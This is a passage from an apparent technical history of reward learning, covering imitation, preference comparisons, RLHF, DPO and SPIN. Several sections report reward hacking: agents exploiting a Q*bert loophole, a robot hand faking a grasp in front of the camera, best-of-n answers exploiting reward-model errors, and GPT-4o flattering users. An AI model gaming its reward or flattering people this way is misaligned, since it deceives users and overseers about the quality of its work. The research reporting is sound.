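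In AlphaGo's search, the network trained to copy human moves worked better than the stronger one trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggested that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas self-play training concentrates on a single best move. The value network, however, learned better from games between the stronger networks. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It still learned partly by imitation, copying the moves its own search had selected.

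### One teacher, three kinds of label

AlphaGo's networks learned from different data, so they don't show which training target is better. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made a more controlled comparison in chess. They took positions from games on Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the winning chances in each position and after each legal move. They then trained similar networks on three tasks:

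- Score a move, given the position and the move.
- Score a position. To play, the program tries each legal move and picks the resulting position that is worst for the opponent.
- Copy Stockfish's best move.

The networks in this comparison had about nine million weights and learned from a million games. None of them searched any further when playing. The table gives ratings relative to the copying network, and a lead of 264 points corresponds to scoring about 82% against it.

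| Task | Chess puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score moves | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Score positions | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Copy the best move | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

A million games provide about 55 million positions but 1.6 billion scored moves, so the move-scoring network had far more training data. Ruoss and colleagues therefore retrained all three networks on 40 million examples each. The difference between scoring moves and scoring positions disappeared, but both still beat copying by about 250 points.

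The network that scored positions agreed with Stockfish only slightly more often than the one that copied moves, but it solved many more puzzles. One likely reason is that the copying network's labels marked a move almost as good as the best one and a move that lost the queen as equally wrong, so the network had little to guide it towards an acceptable move when it missed the best one. The copying network's ranking of all legal moves also correlated much less with Stockfish's (Kendall's tau of 0.116, against 0.215 for the network that scored positions).

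Ruoss and colleagues also attributed the gap to missing information. They suspected that training the copying network on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but didn't test this.

The experiment is weaker evidence for comparison training than it might seem, because the scoring networks were given Stockfish's scores and did not have to infer them from choices. A fairer test would include a fourth network that scores positions but learns only from which move Stockfish picked. It would have the same training objective as the copying network, by the softmax formula, so any difference between the two would come from scoring each resulting position separately. Such a network could also learn from the choices of human experts, who can't score a billion moves.

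Scoring also takes more computation during play, because the program has to run the network once for each legal move, while copying takes a single run. The learned scores didn't transfer well to Fischer random chess, a slight variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places. A network that scored moves dropped from a rating of 2054 to 1539 there.

### When the mistakes are the point

An expert's blunder is a bad training example for a program meant to win, but a good one for a program meant to predict people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a network adapted from the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program. Maia learned from human games on Lichess to predict the moves of players of a given strength. It was much more accurate than strong chess engines, which predict human moves badly.

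Separate versions of Maia covered different ratings, such as 1100 or 1900. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced them with a single model that takes the strength of both players into account. It predicted moves of almost every quality better than the older versions did, and its advantage over the 1900 version was clearest on errors and blunders. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still treated Maia as the best existing method.

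A single evaluation function is poorly suited to predicting the moves of players at different ratings. If players rated 1100 usually fall for a trap and players rated 1900 usually avoid it, no single ranking of the moves can describe both groups. We could fit a separate score for each rating, but it would then measure how tempting a move is rather than how good it is.

### Small errors that add up

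A policy trained by imitation can perform worse than the expert even when it copies nearly every action correctly. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a cloned policy learns from situations the demonstrators encountered but has to act in situations its own choices create. After one mistake, it may face a situation the expert never faced and have no example to follow.

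Suppose a program copying a driver has a 1% chance of leaving the road each second, and it never gets back because no recording shows how. On average, it spends about 0.5 seconds off the road in a 10-second drive and about 37 seconds in a 100-second drive, so making the drive ten times as long increases the time off the road about 70 times. If the program could always return within a second, it would spend only about one second off the road in the longer drive.

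One remedy is to let the program act and have the expert say what to do in the situations it reaches. Ross and colleagues introduced this method, called DAgger, in 2011. It requires an expert who stays available during training, so old game records are not enough. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that inverse reinforcement learning instead requires that the program be able to practise in the environment once it has learned a reward. Plain imitation requires neither an available expert nor practice in the environment.

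*A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR* (2025) presents SAILOR, a system that learns a reward for scoring outcomes and a model of how the world responds to its actions. It uses both to search for a way to recover when it makes a mistake.

Recent theory is more favorable to imitation than the driving example, which assumed a fixed error rate however much data the program had. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe a 2024 result by Foster and colleagues that compares the expert's whole sequences of actions with the program's. If the program can represent the expert's policy and that type of policy is not too hard to learn, the bound on a standard measure of the distance between the two sets of sequences shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recordings. This bound also limits how much worse the program can do than the expert, although errors can still build up over a long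 task.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that one form of inverse reinforcement learning achieves the same 1/n rate when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Earlier guarantees for reward learning were weaker than those for imitation, even though reward learning also uses knowledge of how the environment works.

### Copies that beat their teachers

All these guarantees are about matching the expert. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* says that cloning has no explicit mechanism for improving on the behaviour it copies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, showed that a cloned network can still sometimes outperform the players it copies. They trained networks to predict the next character in written records of Lichess games, using only games by players rated up to a set limit. The networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around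 1500.

This happened only when the networks nearly always played the move they rated most likely. Suppose three players each find the best move half the time, and each has a different favourite mistake for the other half. A perfect copy of the group assigns the best move a probability of 0.5 and each mistake 0.17. If the copy picks moves at random with these probabilities, it is no better than the players. If it always picks the most likely move, it is in effect taking a majority vote among the players, and it plays the best move every time.

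Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect copy of a group's average behaviour can't do better than the group's best member unless it is adjusted to favour the most likely move. In their chess tests, this adjustment raised the 1000 network's agreement with Stockfish's top choice from 23% to 30%. The network's estimated chance of winning rose by an average of about two percentage points per position, but by more than five in some positions, which suggests that much of the gain came from avoiding blunders at critical moments.

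A majority vote makes a mistake more frequent when most players share it. If 60% of players make the same mistake in a position, a program that copies their probabilities makes it 60% of the time, while one that follows the majority makes it every time. A vote among backgammon experts would not have corrected the opening move that TD-Gammon overturned.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues found that these players' moves were less varied in common positions. They suggested that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. That explanation fits the results but is based on only three networks. Zhang and colleagues also stressed that the effect removes errors and does not produce ideas that no expert could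 have had.

Samuel had relied on the same averaging when he argued that random mistakes in checkers books would cancel out. Both copying moves and scoring positions can benefit from it, so a program that outplays its teachers may not have learned why they chose their moves.

### Learning from a ranking of bad examples

Reward learning can go beyond the best example if it knows which examples are better than others. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX for this. It takes a list of demonstrations ranked from worst to best and works in two steps:

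1. Train a network to give each moment a reward, so that the total is higher for the better of two demonstrations. The loss is the Bradley-Terry log loss, with total rewards in place of scores.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible.

Suppose three simulated robots walk 10, 20 and 30 metres, and a ranking favours the longer walks. A reward for distance fits the ranking, and a robot that maximises it will try to go beyond 30 metres. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, and such a reward gives the robot no reason to go further. But a reward for being close to the 30-metre mark fits the ranking just as well as a reward for distance, so whether the robot tries to go beyond 30 metres depends on which reward the network learns.

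Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for someone to rank the demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator, then has the clone play with increasing amounts of random action. More randomness should mean worse play, so D-REX ranks play with less noise higher. It then proceeds like T-REX.

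Both papers tested their methods on Atari games and compared them with imitation. Their demonstrations differed, so the table gives the best one for each paper.

| Game | Best demonstration (T-REX test) | T-REX | Copying | Best demonstration (D-REX test) | D-REX | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 59 | 95 | 30 |
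| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 134 | 248 | 83 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | – | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 720 | 801 | 530 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 930 | 1,123 | 427 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven and on two simulated robots. The D-REX test gives a fairer measure of copying, because the imitation method in the T-REX test was given only the screen images and had to infer which buttons the demonstrator had pressed.

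The demonstrators in these tests were partly trained programs with plenty of room for improvement. The theory behind D-REX suggests that this matters, because it guarantees an improvement only if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible play by more than the combined errors in the learned reward and the new policy. With a discount of 0.99, a reward error of up to 0.01 per step can add as much as 2 points to this bound, so the guarantee doesn't cover a demonstrator within 2 points of perfect. The learned policies also had up to 50 million frames of practice that the copies did not have.

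Maximising an inferred reward can go wrong. In Pong, T-REX learned to prefer long games that neither side won clearly. In Hero it scored zero, while the copying method scored 2,167. D-REX's very high score in Q*bert came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points, so a high game score does not prove that the program learned what the demonstrator was trying to do.

T-REX's main results also relied on rankings by true game score. When people ranked pairs of videos instead, they agreed with the true order between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. With these human rankings, T-REX beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

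### Demonstrators of unknown skill

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, tried to learn a score without a ranking or a good expert. Their data recorded who gave each demonstration but not how skilled that person was. They assumed every demonstrator mixes the same good policy with the same bad one, in different proportions.

This lets a network estimate how likely an action is to be good by predicting which demonstrator took it. Suppose one demonstrator follows the good policy 80% of the time and another 20%, with both following the bad policy otherwise and providing equal amounts of data. The first demonstrator then supplies 80% of the actions from the good policy and 20% of those from the bad one. The method alternates between estimating the scores and estimating the demonstrators' skill. It then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the scores, updating them as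 the program practises.

On simulated control tasks, the method outperformed the imitation methods it was compared with, including plain cloning, even when all the demonstrators followed the good policy only 5% to 15% of the time. It did about as well as methods trained on only the good actions.

The data alone can't show which of the two policies is the good one, because swapping the labels fits the data equally well. This is a small version of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of the player who wants to lose. Pan and colleagues resolve it by asking an expert to label at least one action. One label is enough because they assume there are only two policies. Real demonstrators may have several styles, or be good at different parts of a task, and a single label would not be enough to distinguish them.

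## From expert choices to human feedback, 2008 to 2026

Learning from demonstrations requires someone who can perform the task, even if badly. Some tasks are much easier to judge than to perform. For example, few people could steer a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but most would recognise a good one. From about 2008, researchers began asking people to judge what a program had done instead of collecting demonstrations.

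### Early requests for judgements

In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, in which a person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval. The program learns to predict these signals and takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The person still gives a kind of score, which Tesauro had found unnatural to ask of an expert.

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag asked for rankings instead in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011). They worked on swarms of robots, which are expensive to simulate and differ slightly from one another because of manufacturing tolerances, so they wanted to learn from real robots. Their method repeats four steps:

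1. The robot demonstrates a candidate policy.
2. An expert ranks it against earlier ones.
3. The program uses the rankings to estimate how good any policy is.
4. The program uses the estimate to build new candidates.

Wirth and Fürnkranz's 2013 survey, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the calculation in step 3. Each run of the robot has a list of feature totals μ, and a preference for run 1 over run 2 becomes the constraint w·(μ1 − μ2) ≥ 1 on the weights w, with some violations allowed. This is Utgoff and Clouse's inequality with the same margin, applied to whole runs instead of positions. In the earlier driving example, the two drivers' totals differed by (3, −4). If an expert ranked the first drive higher, the smallest weights that satisfy the inequality would be (0.12, −0.16).

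An expert has the patience to give a program only so many rankings. In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour and colleagues had the program choose its demonstrations to make each ranking more informative. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems, one of them a simulated cancer treatment.

The cancer problem shows why a designer might prefer rankings to a numerical reward. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, point out that a treatment program should put avoiding a patient's death above everything else, but standard reinforcement learning can't handle an infinite penalty. The designer has to pick an arbitrary finite penalty instead, whereas an expert can rank treatments without assigning a number to death.

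Rankings of whole runs are hard to learn from, however, because they don't show which part of the better run made it better. Another method from 2012, by Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues, tried two actions from the same state, followed each to the end and compared the results. But each comparison covered only one pair of actions in one state, so the method needed a very large number of comparisons.

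### Comparing two-second clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare clips one to two seconds long. Their system trained a reward model, a network that scores behaviour and whose scores then serve as the reward. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. Reinforcement learning trained a policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
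2. The system selected pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour. A person marked one as better, called them equal or said they couldn't be compared, in which case the system discarded the pair.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model uses the log loss from comparison training, with each clip's total predicted reward as its score. If P is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip, the loss is −μ log P − (1 − μ) log(1 − P), where μ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 for a tie.

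To allow for careless answers, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people respond at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability of a choice from P to 0.9P + 0.05. Suppose a person chooses a clip that the model scores 5 points below the other. The ordinary loss is 5.0, and the adjusted loss is 2.9. The adjusted loss never exceeds 3.0, however large the gap in scores, so a single mistake has a limited effect on the reward model.

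| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Mostly succeeded, but changes in the background confused it |

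For the robot tasks and the Atari games, most of the people comparing clips were contractors, who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, compared with $25 for computing. The results with human feedback came from a single run per task, so small differences between tasks may be due to chance. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

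Christiano and colleagues also tested whether comparisons are better than scores. On the robot tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons did much better than one that learned from the true total reward of each clip. On Atari, neither was consistently better. The scores were exact, so human inconsistency does not explain the advantage on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues thought learning from scores was harder because the size of the rewards varied so much. They also found that people gave more consistent comparisons than scores, as Tesauro had argued, but reported no measurements of this.

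A reward model trained this way may learn something closer to value. With 1,400 comparisons generated from the true reward, policies trained on the learned reward did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the reward model rewarded behaviour that usually leads to a high reward later. A person watching two seconds of a driving game may also prefer the car that is about to overtake. Such a reward makes learning faster, but the argument about shaped rewards in the cart example implies that it may stop working if the environment changes.

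### Summaries and instructions

Writing answers is another task where people can judge quality more easily than they can define it. Sun and van der Schaar describe a language model's work as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Each token is added to the end of the text, so the effect of each action is completely predictable and only the reward is missing.

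In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI trained language models to summarise posts from the website Reddit. They started with a model that had learned to imitate summaries written by people. Labellers compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and a reward model r(x, y) learned to score a summary y of a post x. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to maximise

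r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and β sets how strongly π is penalised for departing from π_ref. If a summary is 20 times as likely under π as under π_ref and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30. The average log-ratio over π's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution differs from another. Labellers preferred the resulting summaries to human-written summaries of the same posts.

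InstructGPT, which Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2022, extended the procedure to requests of all kinds. Labellers first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each request, and the researchers trained the reward model on every pair in the ranking. Ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs, whereas choosing one chess move from nine gives only eight, because the rejected moves are not compared with each other. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many.

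### What changed since comparison training

Tesauro's network, the 2017 reward model and InstructGPT's reward model all give each option a single score and apply a logistic function to the difference between two scores. The table shows the different ways people and programs use these scores.

| | Comparison training in backgammon | Christiano and colleagues | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares | A strong player choosing his own moves | Mostly contractors | Hired labellers |
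| Could the judge do the task? | Yes | Often not | Often, but not for every request |
| Source of the alternatives | The rules of the game | The policy in training | Language models |
| What gets a score | The position after a move | Each moment of a clip | A whole answer to a request |
| Use of the score | Picks the best legal move | Trains a policy | Trains a policy, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model |

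The source of the alternatives affects what a score can mean. In Tesauro's training, both positions came from the same roll, so shared features cancelled out. Christiano and colleagues' clips usually began in different states. This makes judging harder, because a skilful recovery from a bad start may look worse than clumsy play from a good one, but it allows the reward model to learn whether one state is better than another. With language models, both answers respond to the same request, so the same cancellation occurs. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one request would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a recipe doesn't show that the poem is better.

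How a program uses the score matters even more. A backgammon program picks from about 20 legal positions per roll, so a badly overrated position does harm only when it is one of them. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, which pushes it toward outputs that the model overrates.

### Descent or independent arrival?

Christiano and colleagues appear to have arrived at the idea behind their reward model independently of Tesauro, since they cite nothing by Tesauro, Utgoff or Samuel. They trace the model's formula to Bradley and Terry's model and Luce's choice rule, and compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players. They say they follow the same general approach as Akrour and colleagues.

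Akrour's work can't be traced to backgammon either. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* was partly inspired by learning to rank, the field of RankNet. It uses the same calculation as a ranking method for search engines that Thorsten Joachims published in 2002. Wirth and Fürnkranz's survey cites none of the three game researchers. The longer survey by Wirth and colleagues cites Runarsson and Lucas's work on Othello, but cites Tesauro only for TD-Gammon.

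Some specialists did know of the earlier work. *Learning from preferences*, an encyclopedia entry on the field, credits Tesauro with first formalising learning a score from pairwise constraints, under the name comparison training, and describes Joachims's method as similar. Christiano and colleagues cite several papers from this field, so comparison training may have influenced them indirectly, and a missing citation doesn't prove that they had never heard of it. But they could easily have reached the same loss without it, because the Bradley-Terry formula was already 65 years old.

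The summarisation and InstructGPT papers clearly descend from the 2017 work. They applied its method to text, and Christiano co-wrote all three papers.

### Demonstrations and comparisons as choices

Wirth and Fürnkranz observed that a demonstration is an implicit preference for the demonstrated behaviour over all other behaviour. In 2020 Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan turned this observation into a general framework called reward-rational choice. It treats any feedback as a choice from a set of options, each of which stands for some behaviour. The set contains everything the person could have done if the feedback is a demonstration, and the two options shown if it is a comparison. The probability of choosing each option follows the exponential formula that Ziebart and colleagues applied to routes.

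Suppose a courier cares either about speed or about scenery, and we start out thinking that both are equally likely. Three routes have these rewards:

| Route | If the courier cares about speed | If the courier cares about scenery |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 2 | 0 |
| Coast road | 1 | 2 |
| Back streets | 0 | 1 |

If the courier drives on the motorway with all three routes available, the probability of that choice is e²/(e² + e + 1) = 0.67 for a courier who cares about speed, and 1/(1 + e² + e) = 0.09 for one who cares about scenery. The probability that the courier cares about speed is therefore 0.67/(0.67 + 0.09) = 88%. We can calculate the effect of each possible comparison in the same way:

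| What we observe | Probability if speed matters | Probability if scenery matters | Our belief in speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on the motorway | 0.67 | 0.09 | 88% |
| Prefers motorway to coast road | 0.73 | 0.12 | 86% |
| Prefers motorway to back streets | 0.88 | 0.27 | 77% |
| Prefers coast road to back streets | 0.73 | 0.73 | 50% |

The demonstration is the most informative here, but the best comparison is nearly as informative, and the last comparison provides no information, so it helps to choose comparisons carefully. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

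The framework depends on knowing which options the person had. Suppose the courier's van isn't allowed on the motorway, and the courier takes the coast road. The real choice was between two routes, and we can't infer from it whether the courier cares about speed or scenery. If we wrongly assume that the motorway was available, we become 73% confident that the courier cares about scenery. We know exactly which options a person saw in a comparison, but in a demonstration we have to guess what else they could have done. We may therefore conclude that someone who can't do a backflip doesn't want to do one.

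### Using both sources

Demonstrations and comparisons can make up for each other's weaknesses. A policy that starts out acting at random may never produce anything worth comparing, so it can first be trained to imitate demonstrations. Comparisons can then be used to teach it which of its habits are bad, which it can't learn from imitation alone.

Borja Ibarz and colleagues combined demonstrations with comparisons in 2018. They first trained a policy to imitate human play on Atari games, then improved it with a reward model trained on comparisons. They also turned the demonstrations into comparisons by treating clips of human play as better than clips of the program's play. The combination beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. Like the preferences from a recorded chess move, the automatic comparisons become false when the program outplays the person.

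InstructGPT also learns by imitation first and from comparisons second. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies this order mathematically. It uses expert demonstrations to narrow down the plausible policies, then has an expert compare pairs of runs. It aims to calculate how much the demonstrations reduce the reward lost while the program is still learning from comparisons.

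### When optimisation goes too far

A reward model is accurate, at best, only on behaviour similar to what people have compared. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a reward model that captured only part of the goal, so the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence. Collecting new comparisons throughout training reduces this problem because people then judge the situations that the policy reaches, which is also why DAgger helps imitation learning.

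More optimisation against a reward model can make answers worse, as a small example shows. Suppose that out of every 1,000 answers from a language model, 900 are ordinary, 99 are good and one exploits an error in the reward model. The ordinary answers have a true quality of 0, the good ones 1 and the exploit −5, but the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. We generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n.

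| Answers generated | Average score from the reward model | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | −2.79 |

The reward model judges 99.9% of answers correctly. An error rarely affects the choice among ten answers but usually decides the choice among 1,000. The score keeps rising as the number of answers grows, so anyone watching only the score would miss the decline in quality.

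Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in 2022. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model took the place of people and labelled comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised language models against the smaller ones and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the results:

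- Best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the penalty. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when d = 2, a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-n has a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so this peak corresponds to choosing from about 148 answers. By d = 4, the gold score has lost all of its gain.

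Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results. The KL penalty helped less than one might expect, because its effect was much like that of stopping the training early. However, the experiment measured how far a small model differs from a larger one with similar training, and a reward model may differ from real people in other ways.

People's judgements can also be the problem. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Even a perfect model of the judges would have rewarded this. A similar problem occurred on a much larger scale in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened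 the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. More data of the same kind would not have fixed this, since users did like some of the flattering answers.

One response is to avoid learned rewards where possible. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, trained its first version, R1-Zero, with rules that checked answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics. They did not use neural reward models because they had found that large-scale reinforcement learning could exploit them. Sun and van der Schaar note that most other tasks have no such rules, so developers still have to learn a reward from human data.

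### Direct preference optimisation

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed that a language model can learn from comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the same goal as InstructGPT, which is to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model π_ref. The derivation has five steps:

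1. For a request x, the goal is to maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the model's answers y.
2. Define π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x), where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The goal in step 1 then equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Only the second part depends on π, and it is smallest when π = π*, so π* is the best policy.
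3. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).
4. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same request. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels.
5. Replacing π* with the policy in training gives the loss for a preferred answer y1 and a rejected answer y2:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y1|x)/π_ref(y1|x)) − β log(π(y2|x)/π_ref(y2|x)))

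Here σ is the logistic function. The cancellation in step 4 is essential because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which would be impossible to compute.

DPO is therefore comparison training with an unusual evaluation function. An answer's score is β times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.2 and answer B 0.8, and people prefer A 63% of the time. With β = 1, training on many such comparisons leads to policy probabilities of 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. A's score is then ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41, and B's is ln(0.7/0.8) = −0.13. The difference of 0.54 corresponds to the 63% preference for A. The policy still gives B more often, despite its lower score, because the reference model favoured B so strongly.

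The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so when other answers are possible, it can fall even if the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.4 for the preferred answer, 0.4 for the rejected one and 0.2 for everything else. If training changes them to 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the loss with β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.29, although answers that nobody compared are now three times as likely.

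DPO also inherits a problem from the Bradley-Terry model, which has no best finite score for an option that wins every comparison. If each pair of answers gets a single judgement, training can always lower the loss further by making the rejected answer less likely, whatever the value of β, so the penalty meant to keep the policy near the reference model has little effect. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues pointed this out in 2023 and proposed a loss that aims for a fixed difference between the log-ratios instead. Utgoff and Clouse's 1991 rule had avoided the same problem because it stops once the expert's option leads by 1.

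## Language models that learn a reward from expert examples, 2024 to 2026

Expert data for language models usually pairs each request with one good answer and no record of worse ones. Developers train on these pairs by supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation applied to text. Training raises the probability the model gives to each token of the expert's answer, given the request and the tokens before it. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the whole answer has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. Raising the last token's probability to 0.4 raises the answer's probability to 0.08.

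Like training a network to copy chess moves, fine-tuning on expert text treats every alternative to the expert's choice as equally wrong, whether it is "glad" in place of "happy" or a factual error. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) expresses fine-tuning as a reinforcement learning update in which the expert's token always has a weight of 1. During training, the model always continues text that the expert wrote, so it never practises continuing from its own mistakes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, argues that imitation can teach anything an expert can demonstrate, but nothing that people can judge without being able to demonstrate it.

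From 2024, researchers used answers written by the language model itself as the alternatives to an expert's answer. They did this because nobody can list every answer an expert could have written, whereas a chess program can list the legal moves that a master passed over.

### SPIN

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced a method called SPIN. It starts with a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning and repeats three steps:

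1. The model writes its own answer to each request in the training data.
2. A new copy trains on pairs of answers, with the expert's answer as the preferred one and the model's as the rejected one. The loss is the same as in direct preference optimisation, with the previous version as the reference model.
3. The new copy replaces the old one.

In one example, a user asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The expert admits to having no current data and suggests buses. The model first gave exact percentages, which it had probably made up. After one round of SPIN, it gave no percentages and said it lacked current data. Ordinary fine-tuning had shown the model good answers but had never marked invented figures as a fault.

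Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a seven-billion-parameter model already trained on about 200,000 conversations, reusing 50,000 of the same requests. Over four rounds, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with gains of 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second. Two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning raised the average by less than one point. SPIN also overtook a version of the model trained by direct preference optimisation on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. The expert answers came from OpenAI's models, although Chen and colleagues describe them as human data, so the experiment shows a small model learning from a stronger one.

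The gains should shrink as the model catches up. If each round trains to completion, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

p_old × (p_expert/p_old)^(1/λ)

where λ controls how far the model moves in one round. Suppose a request has two possible answers, and experts give answer A 80% of the time while the model gives it 20% of the time. With λ = 2, the model's share of A goes from 20% to 50%, then 67%, then 74%, and approaches 80%. It stops there because the pairs cancel out. When the model answers like the experts, A beats B in the training data exactly as often as B beats A.

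The model stops at 80% even if A is always the better answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of expert answers limits how well the method can perform, and they suggest changing the target during training to overcome this.

SPIN doesn't always settle at the ceiling. *SPACE* (2025) reports that SPIN and two similar methods peaked and then got worse. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) found a possible reason. After SPIN training, the expert's answers had higher scores than the model's own but were less likely to be generated. This can happen because the score is relative to the model's previous version, as in direct preference optimisation. The paper's alternative, T-SPIN, trains on three answers at a time and stayed stable over all its rounds. With 50,000 expert answers, it averaged 42.56% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 40.65% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same number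 and 42.01% for fine-tuning on 200,000.

### Recognising quality or recognising the author

SPIN never produces a separate reward model. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, trained one from demonstrations. They used a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability D that an answer came from the expert rather than the model. The reward is

r = log D − log(1 − D)

If experts give an answer three times as often as the model does, an ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers of expert and model answers assigns it D = 0.75, and the reward is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. An answer that experts and the model give equally often has a reward of 0.

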